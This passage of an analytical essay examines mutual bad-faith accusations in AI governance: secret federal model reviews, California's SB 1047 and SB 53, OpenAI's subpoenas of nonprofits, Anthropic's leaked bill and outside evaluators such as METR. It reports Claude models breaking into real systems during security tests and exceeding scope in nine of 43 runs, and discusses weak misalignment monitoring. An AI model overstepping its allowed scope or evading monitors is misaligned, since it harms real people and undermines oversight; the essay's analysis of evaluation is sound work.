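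The government said that disclosure could gravely damage national security and reveal confidential customer lists. It has a reasonable case for withholding the lists and the test thresholds, because a developer that knew the exact threshold could train a model to score just below it. The reason for keeping the procedure secret is less clear. In August, The Next Web reported that the tests and thresholds were classified but the framework was not. The government later withheld the framework partly under an exemption for classified information, so either the report was wrong or the framework's status had changed.

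### Why secrecy supports opposite accusations

Outsiders cannot read the rules, so they can accuse the government of hostility or of capture with equal confidence. Allen cites the administration's record of retaliation and argues that Americans should not blindly trust it to act in good faith. The Center for American Progress imagines a president quietly delaying one company's model while approving a competitor's. Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) makes the opposite complaint, that the large companies have read the rules and smaller ones have not. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all commented on a draft.

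Both accusations fit the same facts. An undefined term such as "state-of-the-art" lets officials single out a company they dislike, but it also lets a favoured company persuade them that the term doesn't cover its model. Carpenter and Moss's standard for proving capture requires comparing the draft with the final text, and the government cannot clear itself without publishing both.

The little that is known fits poorly with deliberate capture. In *It feels like early COVID*, Gold reports that people inside the AI companies were still confused about which models the government would review, and an industry that had written its own rules would probably understand them. Confusion within the government is at least as good an explanation. Several agencies were competing for control, and the White House had told CAISI to delete its announcement of new testing agreements, stop communicating with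 the public and stay out of meetings with other agencies.

The NRC partly answered similar complaints by publishing its Action Matrix. A published version of the AI framework could keep the thresholds secret but state who decides, by what deadline, what kinds of evidence a company will see and how to appeal. Companies could then tell a routine delay from a punishment, and everyone else could check whether large companies got the same answers as small ones.

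### The four questions

Both triggering acts were ambiguous. A bypass that exposes software flaws could be a routine imperfection or the first sign of a dangerous failure. Anthropic's reluctance to withdraw Fable could have come from commercial interest or a correct judgement that the finding was minor. The government's letter was so vague that Anthropic could not tell which danger it was meant to address.

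Officials acted about a day after Jassy spoke to Bessent. They talked to Anthropic first, but there is no public sign that CAISI tested the claim before the order went out, although it had the expertise and an existing agreement with the company. The controls lasted 18 days, but the letter set no review date, so Anthropic could not know that they would be temporary. Anthropic complied, called the order a misunderstanding and sent engineers instead of suing, so it did not act on the worst reading of the government's motives.

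The first few days did resemble a hostile attribution spiral. Axios reported that Anthropic's public rebuttal made officials angrier, as did its use of a security expert they considered a "radical Democrat". Both were reactions to a government sanction and, like Amodei's angry memo in the Pentagon dispute, weak evidence of bad faith. The 90-minute deadline and the unexplained letter gave Anthropic's supporters reason to suspect retaliation. The escalation stopped when technical staff took over much of the discussion and both sides had a specific flaw to work on.

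Later evidence has not supported the worst interpretation of the bypass, though most of that evidence comes from Anthropic. Officials had better grounds for doubting how carefully the company controlled access, because it had added about 50 organisations to the list they had approved. The treatment of GPT-5.6 weakens the suspicion that the government targeted Anthropic, but does not eliminate it. The 28 messages that the government is withholding might help resolve this by showing how quickly each company's partners got permission.

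## California's AI safety bills: each side accuses the other of bad faith

People on both sides of the debate over California's two AI safety bills accused each other of lying about them, even though the bills were public from the start. By contrast, most people could not read the federal testing rules of 2026 to check their suspicions. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first California bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, a year later. By then people were also arguing about the motives of everyone involved, including the nonprofits that supported regulation. These nonprofits had no official powers, but they informally did some of the monitoring that tripartism would assign to a third party.

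### SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to test whether a model could help someone attack public infrastructure or cause a similar disaster, follow a written safety plan, and be able to shut the model down. The Markup (2024) reported that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, supported the bill, while Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor and former chief AI scientist at Google Cloud, opposed it.

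The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and the start-up accelerator Y Combinator led a public campaign against the bill. The bill's text did not support their most alarming claims, but it gave some basis for other objections.

| Claim | What the text provided | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| Developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse | Early versions required some statements under penalty of perjury, which covers only deliberate falsehoods | No |
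| Developers would have to prove that misuse was impossible | "Reasonable assurance", later "reasonable care" | No |
| The shutdown duty would end open-source AI | The duty covered only copies under the developer's control, but developers could still be liable for harm from models they had released | Partly |
| The bill would miss dangerous smaller models | It set its threshold by training cost and computing power | Yes |

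The jail claim came from a letter that Y Combinator organised. Wiener called the claim "categorically false", according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. Brookings explained that California courts can convict someone of perjury only for wilfully stating something they knew to be untrue, so a developer who honestly misjudged a model would not have been guilty. a16z had described the same provision more accurately, as a risk of jail for misrepresenting a model's capabilities to the state.

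Y Combinator's version could have been an honest mistake. A founder who learns he must describe a new model's dangers under penalty of perjury might well think he could go to prison for guessing wrong. The mistake became harder to excuse after Wiener published a correction on 1 July.

*Lies and deception*, an article about a16z's campaign, accused the firm of "outright lies". It cited a16z's claim that developers would have to prove their models could not possibly be used for anything hazardous. When a16z said this, the bill required "reasonable assurance" and specified that this did not mean full or even practical certainty. But the February version had asked developers to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, which is closer to what a16z described. The firm may have been working from an old draft, but it had lawyers who could have checked the current one, so it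 was careless at best.

a16z thought Wiener was the one misreading the bill. In August its chief legal officer sent him a 14-page letter arguing that his defence of SB 1047 was "inconsistent with a plain reading" of it (Pirate Wires, 2024). But the firm credited Wiener with wanting to protect Californians and disputed only what the bill would achieve (a16z, 2024). Wiener was similarly polite to Zoe Lofgren, a member of Congress who opposed the bill. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), he called some of her claims "factually inaccurate" but did not suggest that she had invented them. He added that he had not heard of her concerns until her letter arrived.

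The public argument was much rougher. Wiener told Fortune (2024) that he had not appreciated "how toxic the division is", and compared it to the gang rivalry in *West Side Story*. The devil shift would predict some of this hostility, as would the incentives of a campaign. Campaigners who run a website urging voters to write to their representatives gain little by presenting their opponents as well-intentioned.

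In August the legislature removed the perjury penalty and the proposed new state agency, and changed "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care". The main industry opponents did not change their position, which suggests that fear of prison was not their chief objection. They had other objections, such as a16z's concern for start-ups that build on freely released models, which did not depend on the perjury penalty.

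Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He was worried about innovation, but he also objected that the bill covered too little. According to The Hill, he wrote that its focus on the largest models "could give the public a false sense of security" because smaller ones might prove just as dangerous.

#### Anthropic in the middle

Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave his account of the episode in a December 2026 post, translated into Chinese in 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). He had concluded early on that Newsom would almost certainly veto the bill unless at least one large AI company was neutral towards it. He spent weeks rereading the text, drafted alternatives and tried to persuade other companies to soften their opposition, but they decided that even the amended bill was too strict. Anthropic then published a letter of cautious support, and Amodei phoned the governor.

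Both sides attacked Amodei. He says one investor threatened Anthropic like a mafioso to make it oppose the bill. AI safety advocates saw Anthropic's amendments as an attempt to weaken the bill, and Amodei thinks many of them did not understand how unlikely the original was to become law. Nobody can test whether the original would have failed, because Newsom never had to decide on it. Advocates who saw an AI company ask for weaker enforcement could easily attribute it to self-interest, while only people in the private negotiations could confirm Amodei's explanation.

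### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom appointed a group of experts to recommend a better approach. Li, who had opposed SB 1047, helped lead it. Wiener drew on the group's work for SB 53, which required large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The bill also added rules on reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. It did not require developers to build in a shutdown capability, and it did not create new liability for catastrophes.

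Opponents of SB 53 mainly warned that other states would pass conflicting laws of their own, creating a patchwork. This largely came true. New York and Illinois passed their own laws, and Amodei says that SB 53 made it possible to pursue stronger bills in five more states. Opponents also complained that the law would hurt start-ups, but this had much less basis in the text, because the law's main duties applied only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

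Supporters disagreed about what had happened to the bill. In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) describes an industry that lobbied until legislators gave up safety and liability provisions. Amodei says Anthropic had drafted something stronger and that Wiener compromised so that at least one other large company would stay neutral. Both accounts can be true, since legislators could have given in to lobbyists in order to get the bill passed.

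The law soon led to another dispute over wording. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a small watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its published plan required. OpenAI replied that the plan required them only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, and that its tests and internal experts had found this one could not. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test for this ability. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that the plan "doesn't look ambiguous to me", Fortune (2026) reported. Critics were now accusing OpenAI of reading its own promises too narrowly, and they had less reason to give it the benefit of the doubt than in 2024, when companies had read a bill's duties too broadly.

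### OpenAI's subpoenas

One evening in August 2025, while legislators were still debating SB 53, a sheriff's deputy came to Calvin's home with a subpoena from OpenAI. Encode, which had three employees, supported the bill. It had also filed a brief backing some of Elon Musk's arguments in his lawsuit challenging OpenAI's plan to become a more conventional business. According to Calvin's account in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15*, OpenAI requested documents about any role Musk had played in founding Encode, as well as Encode's communications with Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Calvin said no such documents existed.

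OpenAI also asked Encode for private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees, according to The Verge's *OpenAI allegedly sent police to an AI regulation advocate's door*. At least seven nonprofits said they had received subpoenas. Many of the requests covered everyone who had ever funded a group and all its documents about OpenAI's restructuring. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* reports that some groups struggled with the paperwork and legal fees.

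Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that Encode had made itself part of the case by siding with Musk, and that the company wanted to know whether competitors were behind its critics. According to The Decoder, he added that sending a deputy was standard procedure and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53, only commented on how to harmonise it with other rules. The suspicion had some basis, since Musk runs a rival AI company and one of the recipients, the Future of Life Institute, had openly accepted $10 million from him in 2015.

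The recipients saw OpenAI's demands as intimidation. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, wrote that if OpenAI had asked whether Musk funded him, he would have answered "man I wish". Instead, he wrote, it demanded what amounted to a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had talked to about the restructuring (Fortune (2025) quotes his post). He later said that insurers had refused to cover the group because of the publicity.

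OpenAI could not have settled the matter with a polite question, because a group with secret backing would also deny it. A subpoena is a legitimate way to get a more reliable answer. But OpenAI could have limited its subpoenas to each group's funders and any dealings with Musk. It also requested documents about the restructuring, which had some connection to Musk's lawsuit, and messages to legislators about a safety bill, which had very little. The requests for those messages are the best evidence for the nonprofits' interpretation, but they do not establish that OpenAI meant to frighten anyone, since lawyers routinely ask for more than they need.

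Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's mission alignment team, publicly criticised the company. He wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and acknowledged that he might be risking his career. His dissent gave outsiders a reason not to treat everyone at OpenAI as hostile, which Kwon's defence of the subpoenas could not do.

The affair ended without resolving either accusation. Calvin refused to hand over the documents. In late August, a federal magistrate judge had already postponed OpenAI's inquiries into Musk's offer to buy the company and any role Meta played in it, but that ruling did not concern the nonprofits (Koenig (2025), *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*). A jury rejected Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 (Tabios (2026), *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). In his public case against Encode, Kwon had cited its support for Musk's arguments and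 the possibility of hidden backers, but no record of a payment.

### The charge against Anthropic

That same October, Anthropic faced an accusation from the opposite direction. Its co-founder Jack Clark had written in an essay that he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also said it was "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

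Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later Amodei published a long rebuttal of what he called "inaccurate claims", quoting Vice President JD Vance in support of his position. Reid Hoffman, a technology investor whose firm owned a stake in Anthropic (Fortune, 2025), defended the company as "one of the good guys". Because of that stake, his opinion was unlikely to persuade anyone who thought the company was acting out of self-interest.

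Some critics of the industry who want much stricter rules also distrust its support for regulation. Sacks thought companies supported regulation because it would be too strict for their rivals, but Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research centre, had argued two years earlier that AI companies expect regulation and support mild versions of it to head off bolder reform. She pointed to OpenAI's habit of calling for rules on future or unusually powerful models, which would leave out everything it was already selling.

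#### When everything confirms the theory

Someone who believes in regulatory capture can say that a company opposes a safety bill to avoid the cost, supports it to burden competitors or to get a weak law passed before a strong one, and asks for amendments for a mix of these reasons. Because the theory fits every position the company could take, the believer never has to revise it. By Bayes' rule, if strategic and sincere companies are equally likely to support a bill, a company's support does not change the odds that it has a hidden motive.

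A narrower theory can be tested because it would predict that companies support the particular rules that cost their rivals more than themselves. Suppose complying with a safety law costs any developer $10 million a year, and the leading company already spends $9 million of this voluntarily.

| | Extra cost if the law covers everyone | Extra cost if it exempts small firms |
|---|---|---|
| Leading company | $1 million | $1 million |
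| Large rival that has done nothing | $10 million | $10 million |
| Start-up that has done nothing | $10 million | $0 |

Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which exempted start-ups from its main duties. A company trying to crush start-ups would have preferred the first version of the law, so the endorsement is fairly good evidence against Sacks's version of the charge. Anthropic could still have wanted to burden its large rivals, but most of them had already published their own safety plans by 2025, so SB 53 gave it little advantage over them either. Because Anthropic gave up little and gained little by supporting the bill, its support is weak evidence about its motives.

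A company's support for a rule is better evidence of good faith when the rule would restrict that company most. In his December post, Amodei promised to support mandatory audits, outside evaluators with the same access as employees, and waiting periods before a company uses a new model to help build the next one. The waiting periods would most delay the companies that are furthest along in automating their own research, including Anthropic. Still, a promise carries little risk until a particular bill is close to passing, and a company can safely support a strict bill it expects to fail.

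Another test is to compare what a company says publicly with what it asks for in private. In 2023 *Time* obtained documents showing that OpenAI had asked European officials not to treat its general-purpose models as inherently high-risk, while its chief executive was calling for global regulation. These requests supported West's theory better than any public statement could, though they did not strictly contradict the calls for regulation.

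### What researchers know about influence

In an early study, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy. The experts worried mostly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or rules that overemphasised some goals at the expense of others, which is closer to West's fear than to Sacks's. In 15 of the interviews, experts said that companies exert influence by setting the agenda, for example by shaping which risks officials discuss. They mentioned direct advocacy in 13 interviews and academic capture, in which industry money shapes research, in ten. The study describes how influence could work, but it relies on what experts believed, so it cannot show how often companies actually changed a policy.

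Spending records are firmer evidence of efforts to influence policy. Federal disclosures show that OpenAI's spending on lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic's from $280,000 to $720,000. Election spending was soon far larger. In August 2025 a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political fund that began with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group in February 2026.

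None of this measures results. The late changes to SB 53 come closest to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture, because legislators removed specific provisions after specific companies objected. But to meet that standard, a critic would still have to show that the stronger version would have become law.

### The leaked bill

On 16 October 2026, *Politico* published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been sending to congressional offices. Its publication gave the public a rare chance to compare the company's private requests with its public position.

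Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court of this risk, and no other agency could suspend a model. The draft would also have overridden state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting (Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

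The draft angered safety advocates. Calvin said that it made him "viscerally angry" and that it would probably make it harder than under existing law to get a court to stop a dangerous model. He pointed out that under the draft, judges were to consider the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of failing to block it. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, published in Transformer, Hashim (2026) called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already before Congress, partly because the draft set no standards for outside evaluators. But he found it stronger on security and on the risks of automated AI research, which is some evidence against the view that Anthropic simply wanted as little regulation as possible.

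Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered that the draft only put the company's published framework into legislative language, at policymakers' request. He said its damage thresholds came from California law and promised to rewrite the section on state laws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes this reply at length and rejects most of it. He thinks officials facing an irreversible danger must be able to block a model first and argue in court afterwards.

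Amodei later accepted blame for two mistakes. The draft looked like a complete bill when it was meant as one piece of a longer negotiation, and it would have overridden too many state laws. He admitted that he had never read it, but he defended the role for courts. He thought having to convince a judge makes an agency more rigorous, because an agency that can block any model at will tends to become lax when nobody makes it justify its decisions. But a court that owes officials no deference could also make them wait for absolute proof of danger, as the NRC's inspector general thought the agency's staff had done at Davis-Besse.

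The Commerce Department's order in June gave Anthropic an understandable reason to want a judge involved. Hashim attributed the draft to a company protecting itself after a capricious government had targeted it. If he is right, officials' harsh treatment of Anthropic helped produce the bill that made its usual allies distrust it in October.

### The four questions

The texts of the bills were clearer than most of the acts in these disputes, so a reader could check many of the accusations about SB 1047 in an afternoon. The motives behind them were ambiguous. Encode's brief in support of Musk, Anthropic's support for SB 53 and the weak enforcement section of its leaked draft could each have come from conviction, self-interest or both.

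People seldom checked their worst interpretation before acting on it. Lofgren did not call Wiener, and Sacks made his charge in public without addressing the exemption for smaller companies. OpenAI tried to check its suspicion, but its requests were so broad that they looked like punishment. The advocates who attacked the leaked draft had the text and mostly criticised what it would do. Some also inferred, before Anthropic had explained itself, that the company had put its business ahead of safety.

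There is some evidence of a spiral. Amodei believes that advocates who pushed an overly strong bill in 2024, and made it a partisan cause on social media, inadvertently helped create the coalition against regulation that shaped the next two years. That coalition's election fund then gave Anthropic a reason to finance its opponents. But Amodei's account is a participant's impression, and companies with this much money at stake would probably have organised against regulation anyway. The subpoenas are clearer evidence of a spiral, because they gave the nonprofits a new grievance against OpenAI unrelated to the bills.

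Later evidence supports few of the worst readings. Perjury law contradicted the jail claim, and the exemption in SB 53 undercut the charge that Anthropic wanted to crush start-ups. OpenAI's suspicion of Encode remains unproven, as does the suspicion that OpenAI meant to intimidate its critics. The advocates' complaint about the leaked draft held up best, since Anthropic conceded that the draft would have overridden too many state laws. It is still a matter of judgement whether the cause was self-protection, haste or a chief executive who had not read the text. In December, Amodei asked advocates not to attribute every disagreement to Anthropic's commercial interests, though he granted that the company was not free of bias.

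## Outside evaluators: dependent on the companies they assess

The advocates who attacked Anthropic's leaked bill could read the whole text without asking the company, but an outside evaluator usually needs permission from the developer it is assessing, and the developer can withdraw it. Critics therefore suspect evaluators of going easy on companies. Companies, meanwhile, worry that evaluators will leak their secrets or turn a small flaw into a scandal. Both suspicions are relevant to a review of Anthropic that METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published in October 2026.

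### How an evaluation is arranged

Governments test some models themselves, as CAISI did before the June order, but most outside evaluation still depends on agreements that companies can decline. The company also decides what the evaluator may see. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared internal documents, answered written questions and let METR interview staff. For the October 2026 review, METR had only the internal version of one report. Anthropic has since offered much more generous terms, announcing "employee-like access" for a METR team in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR staff now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

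A company that limits evaluators' access may have something to hide, or it may be worried about theft. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and probed its systems for weaknesses in May. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive but considered both incidents near-misses. A security officer at an AI company could reasonably cite them as grounds for keeping confidential files off METR's computers.

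Evaluators often have little time. METR had about three weeks with OpenAI's o3 before its release in April 2025. A company might keep a test short because it fears what a longer one would find, or only because it is in a hurry to release the model. Evaluators may also receive an unfinished version, or one without the safeguards that customers get. Testing without safeguards shows what a model could do if someone got past them, but the company may feel that headlines about the results misrepresent its product.

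Gyges (2026), a harsh critic of METR, acknowledges in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR takes no cash from AI companies for this work but accepts free use of their models. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially.

Companies also want to keep secrets out of what the evaluator publishes. Anthropic says some of its safety information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Readers cannot tell whether a redaction protects a trade secret or hides something embarrassing. METR has therefore negotiated the right to say whether a company redacted anything and whether the missing material mattered. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted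 information was important to its conclusions except where noted.

The last decision is whether to publish the evaluation. METR disclosed that its 2025 report on GPT-5 needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal teams. According to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), Anthropic could block publication of the October 2026 review but has given up its veto over the work of METR's embedded team. It can still require some redactions. A company that opens its files to outsiders needs protection against careless disclosure, but a right to redact secrets provides most of it, so it is harder to find an innocent explanation for a veto.

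### METR's review of October 2026

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports that estimate how much danger its models pose. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) begins with misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", that the misalignment it knows about should do little harm, and that undetected severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. It adds that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe in most of the scenarios it considers.

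METR did not find all of these layers equally convincing. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

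An engineer might agree with a bridge's owner that the bridge is safe for now, but only because nothing heavier than a bicycle crosses it. That reason would no longer hold once lorries began using the bridge. METR's agreement similarly becomes less reassuring as models become more capable.

The internal report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have withheld them because details of what its monitoring misses could help someone evade it. It may also have wanted to look better. Either way, a careful reader of the public version would have formed too favourable a view of the monitoring. METR could correct this by saying which way the withheld evidence pointed without revealing it.

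Anthropic did not veto the review or redact any of it. It sent comments, and METR made minor changes to wording, clarity and method but did not change its conclusions. Anthropic had announced the much wider access for METR's team five days before publication.

### Why METR kept its access

METR had already criticised Anthropic without losing access. In March, METR (2026) disagreed with another of the company's reports, mainly over how it assessed its model's alignment. In May, METR (2026) found that the evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

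METR wrote that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. Because Anthropic planned to revise its report, METR published both its original review and its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), and recommended reading the original. Otherwise Anthropic could have fixed its mistakes and made METR's criticisms look unfounded.

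METR also described the miscounted answer as an error in presenting the evidence and did not suggest that anyone had cheated. Anthropic could therefore correct a number without admitting dishonesty. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had similarly found it much easier to admit an oversight at Davis-Besse than a bad motive.

By October, it would also have been embarrassing for Anthropic to expel METR. Dario Amodei had promised in September to embed outside evaluators, and the company had signed a White House accord pledging AI companies to work with them. Amodei was also publicly welcoming criticism. When Nathan Calvin attacked the leaked bill, Amodei disagreed with the thrust of his comments but told him they came from "a constructive, honest place". *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints the reply. But it was easier to be gracious to Calvin than to METR, because Calvin had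 no access to the company's secrets.

Anthropic also had a practical reason to value METR. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests that were supposed to be simulations. An evaluation partner had built the tests, and a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It came across the fourth in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR, so the prospect of outside review helped before METR had read anything. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

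METR's critical reviews of Anthropic in 2026 all accepted that the risk was low. A company can tolerate a reviewer who criticizes its reasoning but agrees with its conclusion. Nobody knows how Anthropic would treat a reviewer who concluded that a profitable model was too dangerous to use.

#### More access, less published evidence

METR soon used this wider access to examine how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster. This is plausible, because a description of how AI speeds up research is valuable to rivals and could worsen the problem METR was studying. But the redactions also stop anyone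 else from checking whether METR interpreted the evidence correctly, and METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) compared the company's public and private statements. Publicly, Anthropic said that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while its private report gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would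 have been more informative.

The public statement was true but left out how close the estimate was, and an outsider could not have known this without METR. But as evaluators see more, they learn more that they cannot publish, so readers have to take more of the evaluators' judgement on trust.

### Two other sets of terms

The UK AI Security Institute is a government body, so it does not need companies' money, but it does need their cooperation to test models before release. In April 2024, Politico reported that several leading developers had not yet given it this access, months after agreeing in principle to the testing. By the end of the year, the institute and its American counterpart had tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. A reader of the institute's published evaluations would not see that its first difficulty was getting access.

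In August 2026 the institute published results that were embarrassing for Anthropic and itself. It had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with the model's usual cyber safeguards switched off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, as was its standard practice at the time.

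The institute could have blamed Anthropic for the model's conduct, and Anthropic could have blamed the institute's test. According to a list of Calvin's complaints that Mowshowitz summarises, Anthropic had told Congress that earlier incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, and later retreated from that claim. This time it examined all nine transcripts and published its analysis alongside a separate report from the institute. The institute has stopped routinely leaving internet access on. It may also find it easier to publish bad news because it is a public body and no single company can threaten its budget.

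#### OpenAI and FrontierMath

A dispute over a mathematics test went much worse. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research organisation, introduced FrontierMath, a set of difficult unpublished problems. Six weeks later OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about 25% of them, whereas earlier models had solved less than 2%. Epoch did not disclose until then that OpenAI had supported the project.

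In January 2025, a post on the forum LessWrong complained that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, acknowledged that Epoch should have been more open and should have negotiated harder over its contract, which had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch. OpenAI also had access to many of the problems and solutions. According to Epoch, OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them, and Epoch was holding back some problems as a check.

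Many people suspected that OpenAI had trained its model on the test. Nobody has shown that it did, but outsiders could not verify a verbal promise. The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it. This did not prove cheating, because OpenAI had tested an earlier version, probably with more computing power, and Epoch had since changed the set of problems.

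OpenAI had ordinary reasons to pay for a hard test and perhaps to keep its plans quiet before a launch. Because of the secrecy, the public learned about the funding and OpenAI's score at nearly the same time. Epoch's contract kept it from telling readers that OpenAI had paid for the test, which was the fact they most needed to judge Epoch's independence. METR, by contrast, states Anthropic's powers over its reviews at the top of the page, so readers can take them into account from the start.

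### The charge of leniency

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Bank supervisors have legal authority, whereas Anthropic can ask METR to leave. When Gyges wrote afterwards, in September 2026, METR had about 35 employees, only some of whom worked on evaluations, and Anthropic had thousands. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and it shares its building with some of them. Gyges argued that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

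Gyges also thought that METR's finances were less independent than they looked. METR accepts free use of models, which is worth a lot of money. It also received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme funded by Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspected that Coefficient Giving had intended the money for METR but could not prove it. Personal links are easier to document. Holden Karnofsky, who once ran Coefficient Giving under its earlier name, is listed as an author on the Anthropic report that METR reviewed in 2025 (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*).

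Gyges's argument is weakest on motive. Gyges called the comparison with bank supervisors a "malicious lie" intended to sabotage regulation, and called METR complicit for not correcting it. Amodei might simply have chosen a flattering analogy. METR had also already published a clarification in 2024, partly to dispel the idea that it officially oversaw the companies.

Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, in effect replied that month in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She argued that companies' safety claims are still too vague to audit, and that evaluators should instead investigate important questions and publish as much of the evidence as they can. Other scientists would still have to trust that evaluators were not lying, but could then check their judgement. Companies would find it "much harder" to get away with hiring overly friendly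 evaluators.

This answers Gyges only to the extent that companies let evaluators publish the evidence. By Cotra's standard, METR's November assessment was much less transparent than its October review. More transparency would also not change the company's legal power to end the arrangement, which proposals for licensed auditors try to address.

#### What a favourable review is worth

METR has published criticism of more than one AI company. In October 2026, for example, it reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal monitoring (Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026)). But published criticism cannot show how much an evaluator held back.

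As an invented example, suppose there is a 20% chance that a company has a serious problem. An independent evaluator publishes a critical report 80% of the time if the problem exists and 10% of the time if it doesn't. A dependent evaluator reaches the same conclusions but softens half of its critical reports into favourable ones to protect its access.

| | Chance of a serious problem after a critical report | After a favourable report |
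|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluator | 67% | 5% |
| Dependent evaluator | 67% | 14% |

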